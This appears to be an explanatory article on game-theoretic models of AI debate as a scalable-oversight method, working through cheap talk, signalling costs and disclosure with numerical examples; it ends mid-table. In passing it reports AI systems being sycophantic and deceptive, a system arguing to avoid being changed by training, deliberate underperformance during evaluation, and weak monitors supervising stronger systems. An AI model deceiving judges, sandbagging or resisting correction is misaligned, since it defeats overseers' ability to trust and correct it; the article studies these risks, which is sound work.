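# Formal models of AI debate: signalling games, cheap talk and exchanges without a fixed end

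## What is AI debate, and what does it mean to model it as a game?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems answer the same question and argue over their answers before a judge, whose verdict decides which one is rewarded. The judge is a human or an AI model standing in for one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method, and computer scientists and economists have since built several mathematical models of similar exchanges.

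Those models come from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. Debate is such a situation because how good an argument is depends on how the opponent replies and how the judge reads both. Modelling a debate as a game means writing down what each party knows, what it can do and what it is rewarded for, then working out which behaviour is stable.

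### The problem and the proposal

Much of the training that makes AI systems useful relies on a person rating outputs, which the training procedure uses to make highly rated behaviour more common. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how well this can work. A person can demonstrate some tasks. In others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, the person can't perform the task but can recognise when it is done well. In a third group, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point them out, but the person would have to judge whether each alleged flaw is real, and the objection may itself be flawed. In debate, AI systems continue to answer objections with further objections until the dispute reaches something that the judge can settle.

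The underlying problem is called scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes it as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time.

The basic game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
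4. The judge reads the transcript (the question, the answers and the statements) and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who heard only the two answers would choose it. The first debater then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange follows a single path through the tree of possible arguments, leaving out others such as Bali's beaches or the Alaskan summer. It ends when one debater no longer expects a further statement to change the judge's mind. The hope is that one path, chosen by two strong opponents, is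 good evidence about the whole tree. An analogy with complexity theory supports this hope, because a judge with limited computing power can, if the debaters play perfectly, settle questions far harder than any she could check alone.

The debaters choose what to argue for and may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, unlike in a school debate, where one side often must. After training, the user can take a system's answer without running a debate, because the purpose of the debate was to shape how the system answers.

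All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. If the claim holds, they hope that in every equilibrium both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

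Buhl and colleagues place that hope within a larger safety argument. A developer who relied on debate would have to argue, among other things, that training had brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game, and that in such equilibria the system rarely gives wrong answers. The first claim is a question for machine learning and the second for game theory, although Buhl and colleagues add a requirement that economists seldom impose, that honesty should remain the best strategy for debaters with realistic limits on their computing power.

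### The parts of a game of information

Any game in which informed players talk to an uninformed one specifies who knows what, which messages are available, how much sending each message reduces the sender's payoff, what the listener can check, and what each player wants. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) specifies these for debate.

Their game starts with a state of the world, drawn at random from a known distribution. Both debaters see it in full, but the judge does not. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously, then take turns making arguments in some language, under rules that fix what may be said at each point, until a termination condition ends the exchange. The judge can then run one experiment to learn about the world, which takes little effort but may be unreliable. The payoffs depend on the dialogue and the experiment's result. The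 answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, and its distance from the truth is the error of the debate.

Kovařík and Carey also distinguish the debate protocol, which the designer controls, from the environment, which she usually cannot change. The environment includes the possible worlds, their probabilities, the true answers and the range of feasible experiments. The protocol consists of the legal answers, the language, the order and content of arguments, the way the debate ends, the choice of experiment and the rewards. A theoretical result is useful in practice to the extent that the designer can use it to choose the protocol.

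In the basic game, making a statement carries no penalty unless it hurts the debater's chances with the judge. Irving and colleagues say that debate also needs some way to check statements. Two debaters cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads, for example, if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their first experiment, the debaters argued about an image of a handwritten digit and could choose single pixels to reveal but could not falsify them.

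A zero-sum reward makes each debater want to win, but if the reward depends only on the verdict, a debater is indifferent among all the transcripts that win equally well. Several different arguments can support the same correct verdict, and a debater can use its choice among them to convey information about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) therefore analyses debate as a communication channel as well as a way of verifying claims.

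Models of debate differ in how they represent the judge. Kovařík and Carey treat her as a fixed part of the rules rather than as a player. In other models, she announces a rule for picking the winner and must follow it. In the classical economic models, she makes no commitment and does whatever seems best to her after hearing the messages. A result proved for one kind of judge may not hold for another.

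### Equilibrium in a yes/no question

Suppose an AI system has written a program and a judge must decide whether it works. Before anyone speaks, she gives "yes" a probability of 60 per cent, which is her prior. The example has only one debater, because one is enough to define the terms. The debater knows the answer and sends the message "yes" or "no". The judge then gives a verdict and wants it to be right. Without a message, she would say yes and be right 60 per cent of the time.

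The judge is Bayesian: she takes the debater's strategy into account and revises her belief by the rules of probability. Suppose that the debater sends "yes" with probability *p* when the program works and with probability *q* when it does not. After hearing "yes", her posterior belief that the program works is

0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.4*q*).

If the debater always reports the truth, then *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, the posterior is 100 per cent after "yes" and zero after "no", and every verdict is right. This equilibrium is called separating, because the different types of debater (the one with a working program and the one with a broken program) send different messages. If the debater says "yes" in both cases, the equilibrium is pooling, and the posterior after "yes" stays at 60 per cent. If the debater tosses a coin to choose the message, which is called babbling, the message carries no information,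 the posterior is again 60 per cent, and the judge does best to ignore it. In an intermediate case, a debater who always says "yes" about a working program, and half the time about a broken one, moves the posterior after "yes" to 75 per cent.

Which of these are equilibria depends on what the debater is rewarded for. If it is rewarded for correct verdicts, truthful reporting is an equilibrium. If it is rewarded for a "yes" verdict regardless of the truth, truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium, because a debater with a broken program would gain by saying "yes" as well. No equilibrium of this second game gives the judge better than her original 60 per cent. Babbling is an equilibrium under either reward, because the debater has no reason to change its messages if the judge ignores them, and the judge has no reason to listen if the messages are noise. Iakovlev (2026) notes in *Adversarial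 Elicitation* that babbling equilibria are standard in cheap-talk games.

The existence of an honest equilibrium is therefore only limited reassurance, because the same game may also have an uninformative one. A stronger property is for honesty to be a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) is designed to achieve this.

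In a separating equilibrium, the listener can learn the truth even if every message is literally false. In an example of Iakovlev's, an informed agent always wants the listener to take a high action. Half the time the listener mechanically obeys the message, and half the time she works out what it reveals and acts on that. Apart from pooling equilibria, the only equilibrium has the agent say "low" when the truth is high and "high" when it is low. Saying "high" earns the agent the full reward when the listener obeys mechanically, so the agent will say "low" only if that earns the full reward when she interprets the message. It does so only if "low" reveals that the truth is high.

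### Four families of model

Economists have several theories of strategic communication. Four of them matter for debate, and a single property sets each apart.

In cheap talk, sending a message has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, commits nobody to anything, and conveys nothing that can be checked. The program example, as described so far, is cheap talk. In an AI debate, cheap talk includes every assertion that the judge must accept or reject without being able to check it, such as that a debater has examined all the edge cases, that experts agree, or that the opponent's objection is confused. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) model a class of competitive debates, with sides assigned in advance, as cheap talk.

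In a signalling game, the cost of sending a message depends on the truth. Suppose that a "yes" verdict is worth 1 to the debater, and that defending the program in detail costs 0.2 if it works and 1.2 if it does not, because the defender of a broken program has to invent explanations and risks a penalty when one fails. Then only a debater with a working program offers the defence, and the judge can rely on it. A flat cost of 0.2 would deter nobody. Penalties for exposed lies and the effort of keeping a false story consistent under questioning are both signalling costs. The central claim of Irving and colleagues is similar, but it compares how hard it is for one debater to lie with how hard it is for the other to refute the lie. It yields a signalling cost only if a refutation reliably reduces the liar's chance of winning.

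Verifiable disclosure concerns evidence that a player can withhold but not fake. If the program is broken, it fails on some input, and the judge can check this by running it on that input. A debater who knows of such an input may keep quiet about it, but nobody can produce one for a program that works. Quotations from a document the judge can open, revealed pixels, and short calculations she can repeat are also evidence of this kind. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) base their model of debate on verifiable disclosure in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. In their model, the true state of the world limits which arguments each side can make, and the judge commits in advance to a rule for choosing the winner.

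Bayesian persuasion adds commitment. The sender chooses a source of evidence before knowing what it will show, the judge knows how the source works, and the sender cannot tamper with the result. Suppose that 40 per cent of programs are broken and that the sender, who wants a "no" verdict, commits to a test that flags every broken program and two thirds of the working ones. The test then flags 80 per cent of all programs, and half of those are broken. If the judge says "no" when the two possibilities are equally likely, she says it 80 per cent of the time. Her reasoning is correct, but she is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as without the test, so only the sender benefits.

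Persuasion is the loosest fit for debate as Irving and colleagues describe it, because their debaters already have their information when they choose each statement. The cases closest to persuasion are a debater who names a test before anyone has run it and lets the judge see the result, and a model with fixed weights whose reporting habits the judge has measured beforehand.

An actual transcript will usually combine features of these families of models. For example, a debater may quote a line of code, which the judge can check, and then explain why the line matters, which the judge may be unable to check. The debater also knows that the opponent may expose an error and trigger a penalty. A theorem about one family applies only to the part of the exchange that satisfies its assumptions.

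### Why the question is live

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's research body for the risks of advanced AI, has put these questions to economists. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, notes that current models already behave sycophantically and deceptively, and asks what they will choose to reveal as they become more strategic. One problem it lists is how these choices interact with debate protocols, and under what assumptions the protocols fail. The tools it suggests are cheap talk, verifiable disclosure, persuasion and delegation (the theory of how much discretion to leave to a better-informed agent). Signalling is not among them, which is a little odd given how much of the case for debate depends on lies being costly.

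UK AISI also points out one reason the economic models may not carry over to AI debate. They mostly take the sender's preferences as given, whereas training can change an AI system's preferences in response to what it has just said. A system that knows this may argue to avoid being changed, and not only to win the debate.

In 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants of the Alignment Project, an international fund that had grown to £27 million and drawn more than 800 applications. One grant went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues for work on mechanism design (how to choose rules so that self-interested players produce a good outcome) and information design (how to choose what players get to know). Their project studies how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what designers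 can achieve by making systems remember or forget.

The grant supported *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which appeared in September and studies AI agents whose preferences and abilities are both unknown to the designer. Its key assumption, which has the same form as verifiable disclosure, is that a system can pretend to be less capable than it is but cannot pass a test beyond its ability. The five applications include a system that underperforms on purpose during evaluation, rival agents with linked rewards, and a weak monitor that supervises a stronger system. None of them is a debate before a judge. Bergemann and colleagues describe their framework as static and leave a full treatment of repeated interaction to future work.

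## Can a judge learn anything from opposed debaters whose words are free and uncheckable?

In the program example, a lone debater who wanted a "yes" verdict whatever the truth could not improve the judge's guess by talking. Adding an opponent who wants a "no" verdict doesn't help either if the debaters' statements are cheap talk, they have the same information, and their interests are exactly opposed. The judge can do better if the debaters have different information or their interests are not exactly opposed, though often only in fragile equilibria.

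### What one biased speaker can convey

The theory starts with a single speaker whose interests conflict only partly with the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender that knows the state of the world and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. In the standard worked case, the state is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver's action *y* is also a number. The receiver loses (*y* − θ)², so she wants to match the state. The sender loses (*y* − θ − *b*)², so it wants an action that exceeds the state by *b*, its bias. Both know *b*. For instance, if θ is the share of inputs that a program handles correctly, and the sender is an AI system that would like the judge to believe a figure 5 percentage points above the truth, then *b* = 0.05.

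The sender cannot report the exact number in equilibrium. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would add 0.05 to the truth, and if the receiver subtracted 0.05 to compensate, the sender would add 0.10. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain that talk can still be useful because messages need not have precise meanings. If the receiver only ever draws one of a few conclusions, even the smallest exaggeration available may be larger than the sender wants.

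A short calculation limits how many conclusions there can be. Take two neighbouring actions that the sender can bring about in equilibrium. At some state *a* the sender is indifferent between them, so its ideal action, *a* + *b*, lies halfway between the two. The receiver takes the lower action only when the state is at or below *a*, so that action is at most *a*. This puts it at least *b* below the midpoint, so the two actions are at least 2*b* apart. Only finitely many actions with such gaps fit between 0 and 1. The sender's message therefore tells the receiver only which of several intervals contains the state. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*,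 but the theorem still holds.

The same indifference condition fixes the cut points between the intervals. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, works them out for a version that puts the bias on the receiver's side. With the bias on the sender's side, the steps are as follows. A receiver who learns that the state lies between two cut points chooses the midpoint. At each cut point *a*ᵢ the sender's ideal action must be equally far from the midpoints on either side:

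*a*ᵢ + *b* − (*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 = (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2 − (*a*ᵢ + *b*).

Rearranging gives *a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*, so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. *N* intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. When *b* = 0.05, this expression equals 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so at most three fit. The lowest interval then has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and the next is 0.2 longer.

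| The sender reports that the state lies between | The receiver's action |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 |
| 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.300 |
| 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 |

At the cut point 0.133, the sender wants an action of 0.183, which is 0.117 away from both 0.067 and 0.300. Low reports are more precise than high ones because they go against the sender's interest. The receiver's average squared error falls from 0.083 without any message to 0.016. The same game also has an equilibrium with two intervals, divided at 0.4, and a babbling equilibrium. When *b* is 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

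A debater who wants only to win falls outside this scale, because it wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. Farrell and Rabin call the babbling equilibrium absurd when speaker and listener want the same thing, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie. A judge also understands a debater's words, but the debater does have a reason to lie, and a shared language does not remove it.

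### Why an exactly opposed rival does not help

Suppose two debaters now argue over the program. Pro wins if the judge says it works, and Con wins if she says it is broken. Both know the truth and care only about winning. The judge has only their messages and her prior of 60 per cent that the program works. The following derivation applies standard zero-sum game theory and does not come from a paper on debate.

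1. Fix any strategy for the judge. It gives, for every pair of messages, a probability *W* that she says "works". She cannot see the truth, so *W* depends on the messages alone.
2. Pro wants *W* to be as high as possible and Con wants it as low as possible, so between them they play a zero-sum game.
3. Both debaters have the same messages available whether the program works or not, and the messages cost nothing in either case. The game is therefore the same in both states.
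4. By the minimax theorem, every equilibrium of a finite zero-sum game gives Pro the same probability of winning. Call it *v*, the value of the game.
5. Pro therefore wins with probability *v* when the program works and with probability *v* when it is broken. The verdict is independent of the truth.

The judge is right with probability 0.6*v* + 0.4(1 − *v*). This reaches its maximum of 0.6 only at *v* = 1, when she says "works" every time, which she could do without a debate.

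Consider a judge who is impressed by detail and gives a "works" verdict with these probabilities:

| | Con gives details | Con is brief |
|---|---|---|
| **Pro gives details** | 60% | 90% |
| **Pro is brief** | 30% | 60% |

Pro and Con each do better by giving details, whatever the other does. Both therefore give details whether the program works or not, and the judge says "works" 60 per cent of the time in either case. She is right 52 per cent of the time, which is worse than if she had ignored the debaters.

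The derivation allows the debaters to say different things in the two states. The transcript may shift the judge's belief a little, say from 60 to 65 per cent, but in equilibrium it can never make "broken" the more likely answer, because she would then be right more often than if she had relied on her prior alone. If her prior is exactly 50 per cent, the transcript cannot shift her belief at all, because any shift would let her do better than chance.

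Extra rounds make no difference. In a longer debate, a strategy specifies an opening statement and a response to everything the opponent might say. Each pair of strategies leads to a transcript, and the judge's rule turns the transcript into a probability of winning. The table of these probabilities is much larger than for a single round, but its entries still do not depend on whether the program works. The same is true if the judge asks questions, since she can base them only on what she has already heard. The proof covers any finite number of rounds. It does not apply to one sender whose interests partly match the receiver's, where a long conversation can convey more than a single message.

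Announcing a rule in advance and sticking to it doesn't help the judge either, because the derivation holds for any *W*, including rules she would later regret. In most models of advice, commitment helps a great deal. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, points out that a policymaker who could commit might threaten two experts with a policy they both dislike if their reports disagree. A zero-sum debate has no outcome that both debaters dislike, since whatever hurts Pro helps Con. A designer could give up the zero-sum reward and penalise both debaters for disagreeing, but two debaters who told the same lie would escape the penalty.

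The derivation gives one answer to UK AISI's question of when debate protocols fail. They fail when the debaters have the same knowledge and exactly opposed rewards, and the judge can learn the truth only from their free and uncheckable words. If the judge can test even one statement, the table of winning probabilities may differ between a working program and a broken one, and step 3 no longer holds. The debaters' payoffs also depend on the truth if lying has a cost, as in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*.

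The same step fails when the judge has evidence of her own. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) adds a noisy private signal for the receiver to Crawford and Sobel's model. This signal can make the sender's report less informative, which may offset part of what the receiver gains from having it.

### Debaters who choose their own answers

Pro and Con had fixed sides, but in the model of Irving and colleagues the debaters choose their own answers. Each debater's chance of winning is still the same in every state, but the winning answer may now be the true one. If both debaters always give the right answer and the judge picks the winner by tossing a coin, the outcome is always correct, and neither debater can gain by lying because what they say doesn't affect the toss.

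This honest equilibrium exists only because the reward has stopped depending on the answers. Call the debaters A and B, and write *W*(yes, no) for the probability that A wins when A says "yes" and B says "no". If the truth is "yes" and both are honest, A must not gain by switching to "no", and B must not gain either:

*W*(no, yes) ≤ *W*(yes, yes) ≤ *W*(yes, no).

If the truth is "no", the same two conditions give

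*W*(yes, no) ≤ *W*(no, no) ≤ *W*(no, yes).

The two chains of inequalities form a loop, so all four probabilities must be equal. If the judge ever favours the more plausible of two conflicting answers, the equilibrium no longer holds. The same is true when debaters add arguments to their answers, because the inequalities also apply to whole strategies. A debater who argues as they would if the opposite were true must therefore win just as often.

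A careful judge will favour one answer when the debaters disagree. Suppose that each debater occasionally misreads the program, independently of the other and equally often in either direction. When they disagree, one of them has made a mistake, but the judge cannot tell which, so her belief that the program works stays at the prior of 60 per cent. She therefore does best to side with the debater who says that it works. Both debaters then do best to say that it works every time, and she learns nothing from them.

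### When each debater holds part of the answer

The derivation also assumed that both debaters know the truth. Suppose instead that there are two switches, each set to on or off by a separate fair coin toss. A sees only one switch, B sees only the other, and the judge must say whether the settings differ. A wins if she says they differ, and B wins if she says they match. Without messages, she would be right half the time.

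Suppose A and B report their switches simultaneously. If both are honest, the judge compares the reports and is always right. A cannot gain by lying, because B's switch is equally likely to be on or off, so A wins half the time whatever it reports. The same is true of B. An equilibrium can therefore reveal the whole truth even though the rewards are exactly opposed, because neither debater knows enough to tell which report would help it.

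When the odds are unequal, fully honest play is no longer an equilibrium, but the judge can still learn from the reports. Suppose that B's switch is on 60 per cent of the time. If B always reported honestly, A would always report "off" and win 60 per cent of the time. In another equilibrium, B reports "off" one time in six when its switch is on. B's two reports are then equally common, so A has nothing to gain by lying. The judge knows B's setting for certain after "on" and with 80 per cent confidence after "off", so she is right 90 per cent of the time.

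Overlapping knowledge is a bigger problem. If A has a hint about B's switch that is right 60 per cent of the time, A can report the opposite of whatever the hint suggests and win 60 per cent of the time. A's report then carries no information about A's own switch. This objection applies particularly to debates between two copies of one AI model, because they are likely to share most of what they know.

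Speaking in turn is even worse for the judge. If B hears A's report before answering, B can copy it, and a judge who compares the two reports will always say that the switches match. No other way of judging a single exchange of this kind helps her, because after any report from A, B gives whichever reply is best for B, regardless of its own switch. The verdict then depends only on what A said, and A's switch alone is no evidence of whether the two switches differ. In most proposed debates the debaters take turns, so a designer who wanted to use information divided in this way would need at least some simultaneous statements.

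Even when the debaters report simultaneously, they are honest only because they are indifferent. A and B each win half the time whether they are honest, lie or babble, so training that rewards only wins gives neither an incentive to be honest.

### When the debaters' interests only partly conflict

Economists have stronger results for experts whose interests differ from the listener's and from each other's but are not exactly opposed. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second expert to Crawford and Sobel's model. Both experts know the state, and everyone knows their biases. The experts speak publicly and in turn, much as debaters do. No equilibrium of this model fully reveals the state.

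If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker does no better with both than with the less biased one alone. In one of the paper's examples, the biases are 1/40 and 1/9, and the two experts together divide the range into four intervals, with cuts at about 0.006, 0.122 and 0.339. The average squared error is about 0.025. By the formula for a single sender, the less biased expert alone can produce at most four intervals, with cuts at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the error is then 0.008.

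Opposite biases are more useful. Krishna and Morgan show that two experts who would reveal nothing if consulted separately can together reveal the state exactly over part of its range. But two extremists reveal nothing, alone or together, and hearing both experts has no benefit if an extremist speaks last. These exceptions matter for debate because a debater who wants only to win would not settle for a compromise in any state, which makes it as extreme as an expert can be.

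Battaglini shows that when two experts with opposite biases report simultaneously on a state that varies along one dimension, an equilibrium can reveal the state fully as long as the sizes of their biases add up to no more than half the length of the range of possible states. These equilibria depend on what the listener would believe if the reports disagreed. Because such disagreements never occur in equilibrium, a theorist may choose those beliefs freely. If each expert has a small chance of observing the wrong state, disagreements do occur, and Bayes' rule determines what the listener should believe after them. In that case, no equilibrium is fully revealing if both biases are large, though this does not rule out partially revealing equilibria.

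The result is very different with two dimensions. One of Battaglini's examples is the debate over the Clean Air Act in the United States House of Representatives in 1977, where the car industry argued almost entirely about jobs and environmentalists almost entirely about health. In the model, the outcome is the policymaker's choice plus an unknown shift, and both have two coordinates. The policymaker wants the outcome (0, 0). Suppose one expert wants (0, 5), and so agrees with her about the first coordinate, while the other wants (5, 0), and so agrees with her about the second. She believes each expert only about the coordinate on which it agrees with her. If the expert who wants (0, 5) misreports the first coordinate by *d* while the other is honest, the outcome is (*d*, 0) and the first expert's loss rises from 25 to 25 + *d*², so any such lie makes it worse off.

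The result does not depend on the size of the disagreement, and would be the same if the experts wanted (0, 5000) and (5000, 0). *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) states that full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict of interest. When the experts' ideal points do not lie on the axes, the policymaker can draw new axes. For each expert, she chooses a line through her own ideal point on which the expert prefers no other point to that ideal, and she uses the two lines as coordinates. The equilibrium survives small errors of observation. With quadratic losses, it also survives if the experts try to agree on their reports beforehand, because no other pair of reporting strategies is stable given how she responds.

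The construction requires the two lines to point in different directions, but for exactly opposed experts they coincide. If one expert wants (5, 0) and the other wants (−5, 0), both agree with the policymaker about the second coordinate, and she can learn it from either of them. The experts want opposite things on the first coordinate, and neither has a reason to be honest about it. Zero-sum rewards also violate Battaglini's assumption that each expert's payoff is strictly concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak and falls ever more steeply on either side. If one debater's payoff has that shape, the other's is the same curve upside down, which is not strictly concave.

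In theory, even a slight departure from exact opposition is enough, because the lines only need to differ slightly in direction. In practice, though, the point where two nearly parallel lines cross is very sensitive to error. If they meet at an angle of one degree, a small error in the position of one line moves the crossing point about 57 times as far.

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a simplified version of Battaglini's model in the laboratory, with two possible values on each of two dimensions. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one, and how much more depended partly on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on one of the dimensions. A debater whose reward depends only on a yes/no verdict has no dimension on which its interests match the judge's. To use Battaglini's result, a designer would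 have to let the judge decide at least two things, and reward the debaters so that each agreed with her about a different one.

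## What gives the honest debater an advantage?

Pro and Con's arguments didn't tell the judge whether the program worked, because the two debaters faced the same contest either way. The truth can affect the verdict only if false claims fare differently from true ones. In signalling theory, the difference lies in how much making each claim lowers the debater's payoff.

### Spence's condition

The standard example is from *Job Market Signaling*, in which Spence (1973) asked how an employer can distinguish productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them. The less productive workers produce 1 and the more productive ones produce 2. An education of level *y* costs the first group *y* and the second group *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y*\* raises a worker's wage by 1. This raise exceeds the cost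 of the education for the less productive workers only if *y*\* is less than 1, and for the more productive ones only if *y*\* is less than 2. Any *y*\* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even though education doesn't affect what anyone produces.

In general, a message separates two types of sender if it costs the honest type less than it gains from being believed, and costs the dishonest type more than it gains. A cost that is the same for both types cannot separate them. Once the groups have separated, a higher cost gives the employer no more information, so raising *y*\* from 1.1 to 1.9 only makes the productive workers worse off.

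### Debate's central claim as a condition on costs

Irving and colleagues claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In Spence's terms, this is a claim about expected costs. Lying has no immediate cost, but the debater incurs one later if the opponent finds the flaw and the judge accepts the objection. Making a true claim also has an expected cost, because an opponent may convince the judge of a flaw that isn't there. The honest debater has an advantage if the expected cost of lying is sufficiently larger than that of making a true claim.

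The honest debater has an advantage only if a false argument contains a flaw that the opponent can isolate. Irving and colleagues want a single exposed flaw to be enough to defeat a debater who has made several arguments, but they concede that judges may find this unintuitive. A judge who has seen a minor point refuted may still believe an emotionally convincing one made alongside it. The rule also works poorly for a case built from many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues therefore propose that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated it.

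The opponent must also be able to find the flaw and have a reason to point it out. It has a reason because the reward is zero-sum, but its ability to find the flaw depends on the two debaters being about equally strong.

Finally, the judge must accept good objections and reject bad ones. Kovařík and Carey observe that this is easy in a game of Go, because anyone can see who won. A judge of open-ended arguments has no such score. She may also have belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether she already believes its conclusion.

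### A small model of exposure

Suppose a debater can either claim that a program works or concede that it does not. Conceding pays 0 and winning pays 1. If the claim is false, the opponent exposes it with probability *q*, and the debater then loses *L*. The expected payoff from lying is

(1 − *q*) − *qL*,

which is zero or less when *q* is at least 1/(1 + *L*). If exposure costs as much as winning pays (*L* = 1), the opponent must catch at least half of all lies to deter lying. If it costs four times as much, catching one in five is enough.

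A heavier penalty also falls on honest debaters whom the judge wrongly rejects. Let *r* be the probability that this happens to a true claim. An honest debater will speak up only if *r* is less than 1/(1 + *L*), so the penalty separates true claims from false ones when

*r* < 1/(1 + *L*) ≤ *q*.

If *q* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.1, any penalty *L* between about 2.3 and 9 will work. With a smaller penalty, debaters gain by lying, and with a larger one, honest debaters do better to concede. A designer can raise the penalty to compensate for a low rate of exposure, but no penalty works if *r* is as high as *q*, meaning that the judge is as likely to accept a bad objection as a good one.

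The model assumes that the judge accepts every surviving claim, but a careful judge might not. Suppose that only 30 per cent of programs work, that *q* is 0.3 and *L* is 1, and that the judge never rejects a true claim by mistaking a bad objection for a good one. If every debater with a broken program lied, only 38 per cent of surviving claims would be true, and she would do better to reject them all. In equilibrium, debaters with broken programs lie 61 per cent of the time, and she accepts 43 per cent of surviving claims. Doubling *L* raises her acceptance rate to 86 per cent but does not reduce the lying, because the rate of lying has to keep her undecided between accepting and rejecting, and that rate does not depend on *L*. Lying stops only when *L* reaches 2.3.

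*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) analyses a related game, in which a detector gives the receiver imperfect evidence that the sender is lying. The sender in this game also mixes truth and lies when prior beliefs fall in a middle range. The paper measures a detector by its truth-induction rate, the proportion of messages that are true in equilibrium.

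### When the reward is only a win or a loss

The basic debate game has no separate penalty for exposure. An exposed liar loses, just as a debater who concedes does, so *L* is 0 and the threshold rises to 1. A debater assigned to the false side will therefore lie unless exposure is certain. The judge may still learn something from the debate, because if honest debaters win 80 per cent of the time, her verdicts are right 80 per cent of the time.

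Debaters who choose their own answers do better to give the true answer, as their opponent does, than to concede. If both give it, each wins half the time. Let *q* now stand for the probability that an honest debater beats a lying one. Debaters who switch to a lie win with probability 1 − *q*, so lying does not improve their chances if *q* is at least 0.5. This is the same threshold as for *L* = 1, because a debater who starts from an even chance has as much to lose as to gain. The true answer can have an advantage in every state of the world when the chance of exposure depends on the truth, but not when all claims are equally easy to make and cannot be checked.

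Debaters who can tell which questions favour lying will lie on those questions, even if honesty wins more than half the time on average. Suppose honesty wins 70 per cent of the time on nine tenths of questions and 30 per cent on the rest. The average is 66 per cent, but a debater who recognises the remaining tenth will lie on those questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* distinguishes protocols that make debaters honest on all but a small fraction of questions from its own protocol, which aims to make honesty the best policy on every question.

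Irving and colleagues point out that rewarding debaters only for winning also encourages a losing debater to gamble. Suppose a debater who is behind has a 10 per cent chance of winning by staying honest, and a 20 per cent chance with a misleading statement that will otherwise be exposed. If only winning counts, the debater will mislead. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1, and the other the negative of that score. If a narrow win scores 0.2, a narrow loss −0.2 and exposure −1, honesty scores −0.16 on average and misleading scores −0.76.

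Graded scores require more information from the judge. They also keep the game zero-sum, so the accuser gains whatever an exposed liar loses. A severe penalty for lying therefore also creates a large reward for a successful false accusation, and it may raise *r* as well as *q*.

### How much information lying costs can buy

Many disputes are about degree, such as how reliable a program is. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. When the true state is *t*, a sender with an upward bias *b* incurs a cost of *k*(*x* − *t*)² for reporting *x*, where *k* scales the cost. A fixed chance of detection would produce a cost of this shape if penalties grew faster than the size of the lie.

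The first result is that language becomes inflated. If the receiver took every report at face value, a slight exaggeration would cost almost nothing and gain something, so every sender would exaggerate. The receiver learns to discount the reports, and a sender who then told the plain truth would seem worse than it is. Let ρ(*t*) be the report in state *t*. Seeming slightly better is worth 2*b* per unit to the sender, and raising the report costs 2*k*(ρ − *t*) per unit. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

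ρ′(*t*) = *b* / (*k*(ρ(*t*) − *t*)).

Each low state leads to a different inflated report, so the receiver can work backwards to the true state. Reports cannot go above 1, so senders in high states cannot exaggerate enough to stay distinct, and they pool by all reporting 1. The table applies Kartik's formulas to a bias of 0.25, the smallest bias at which cheap talk is useless.

| Intensity of lying cost, *k* | States the receiver learns exactly | Report when the truth is 0.5 | Receiver's average squared error |
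|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | None | Uninformative | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | Below 0.12 | 1 | 0.056 |
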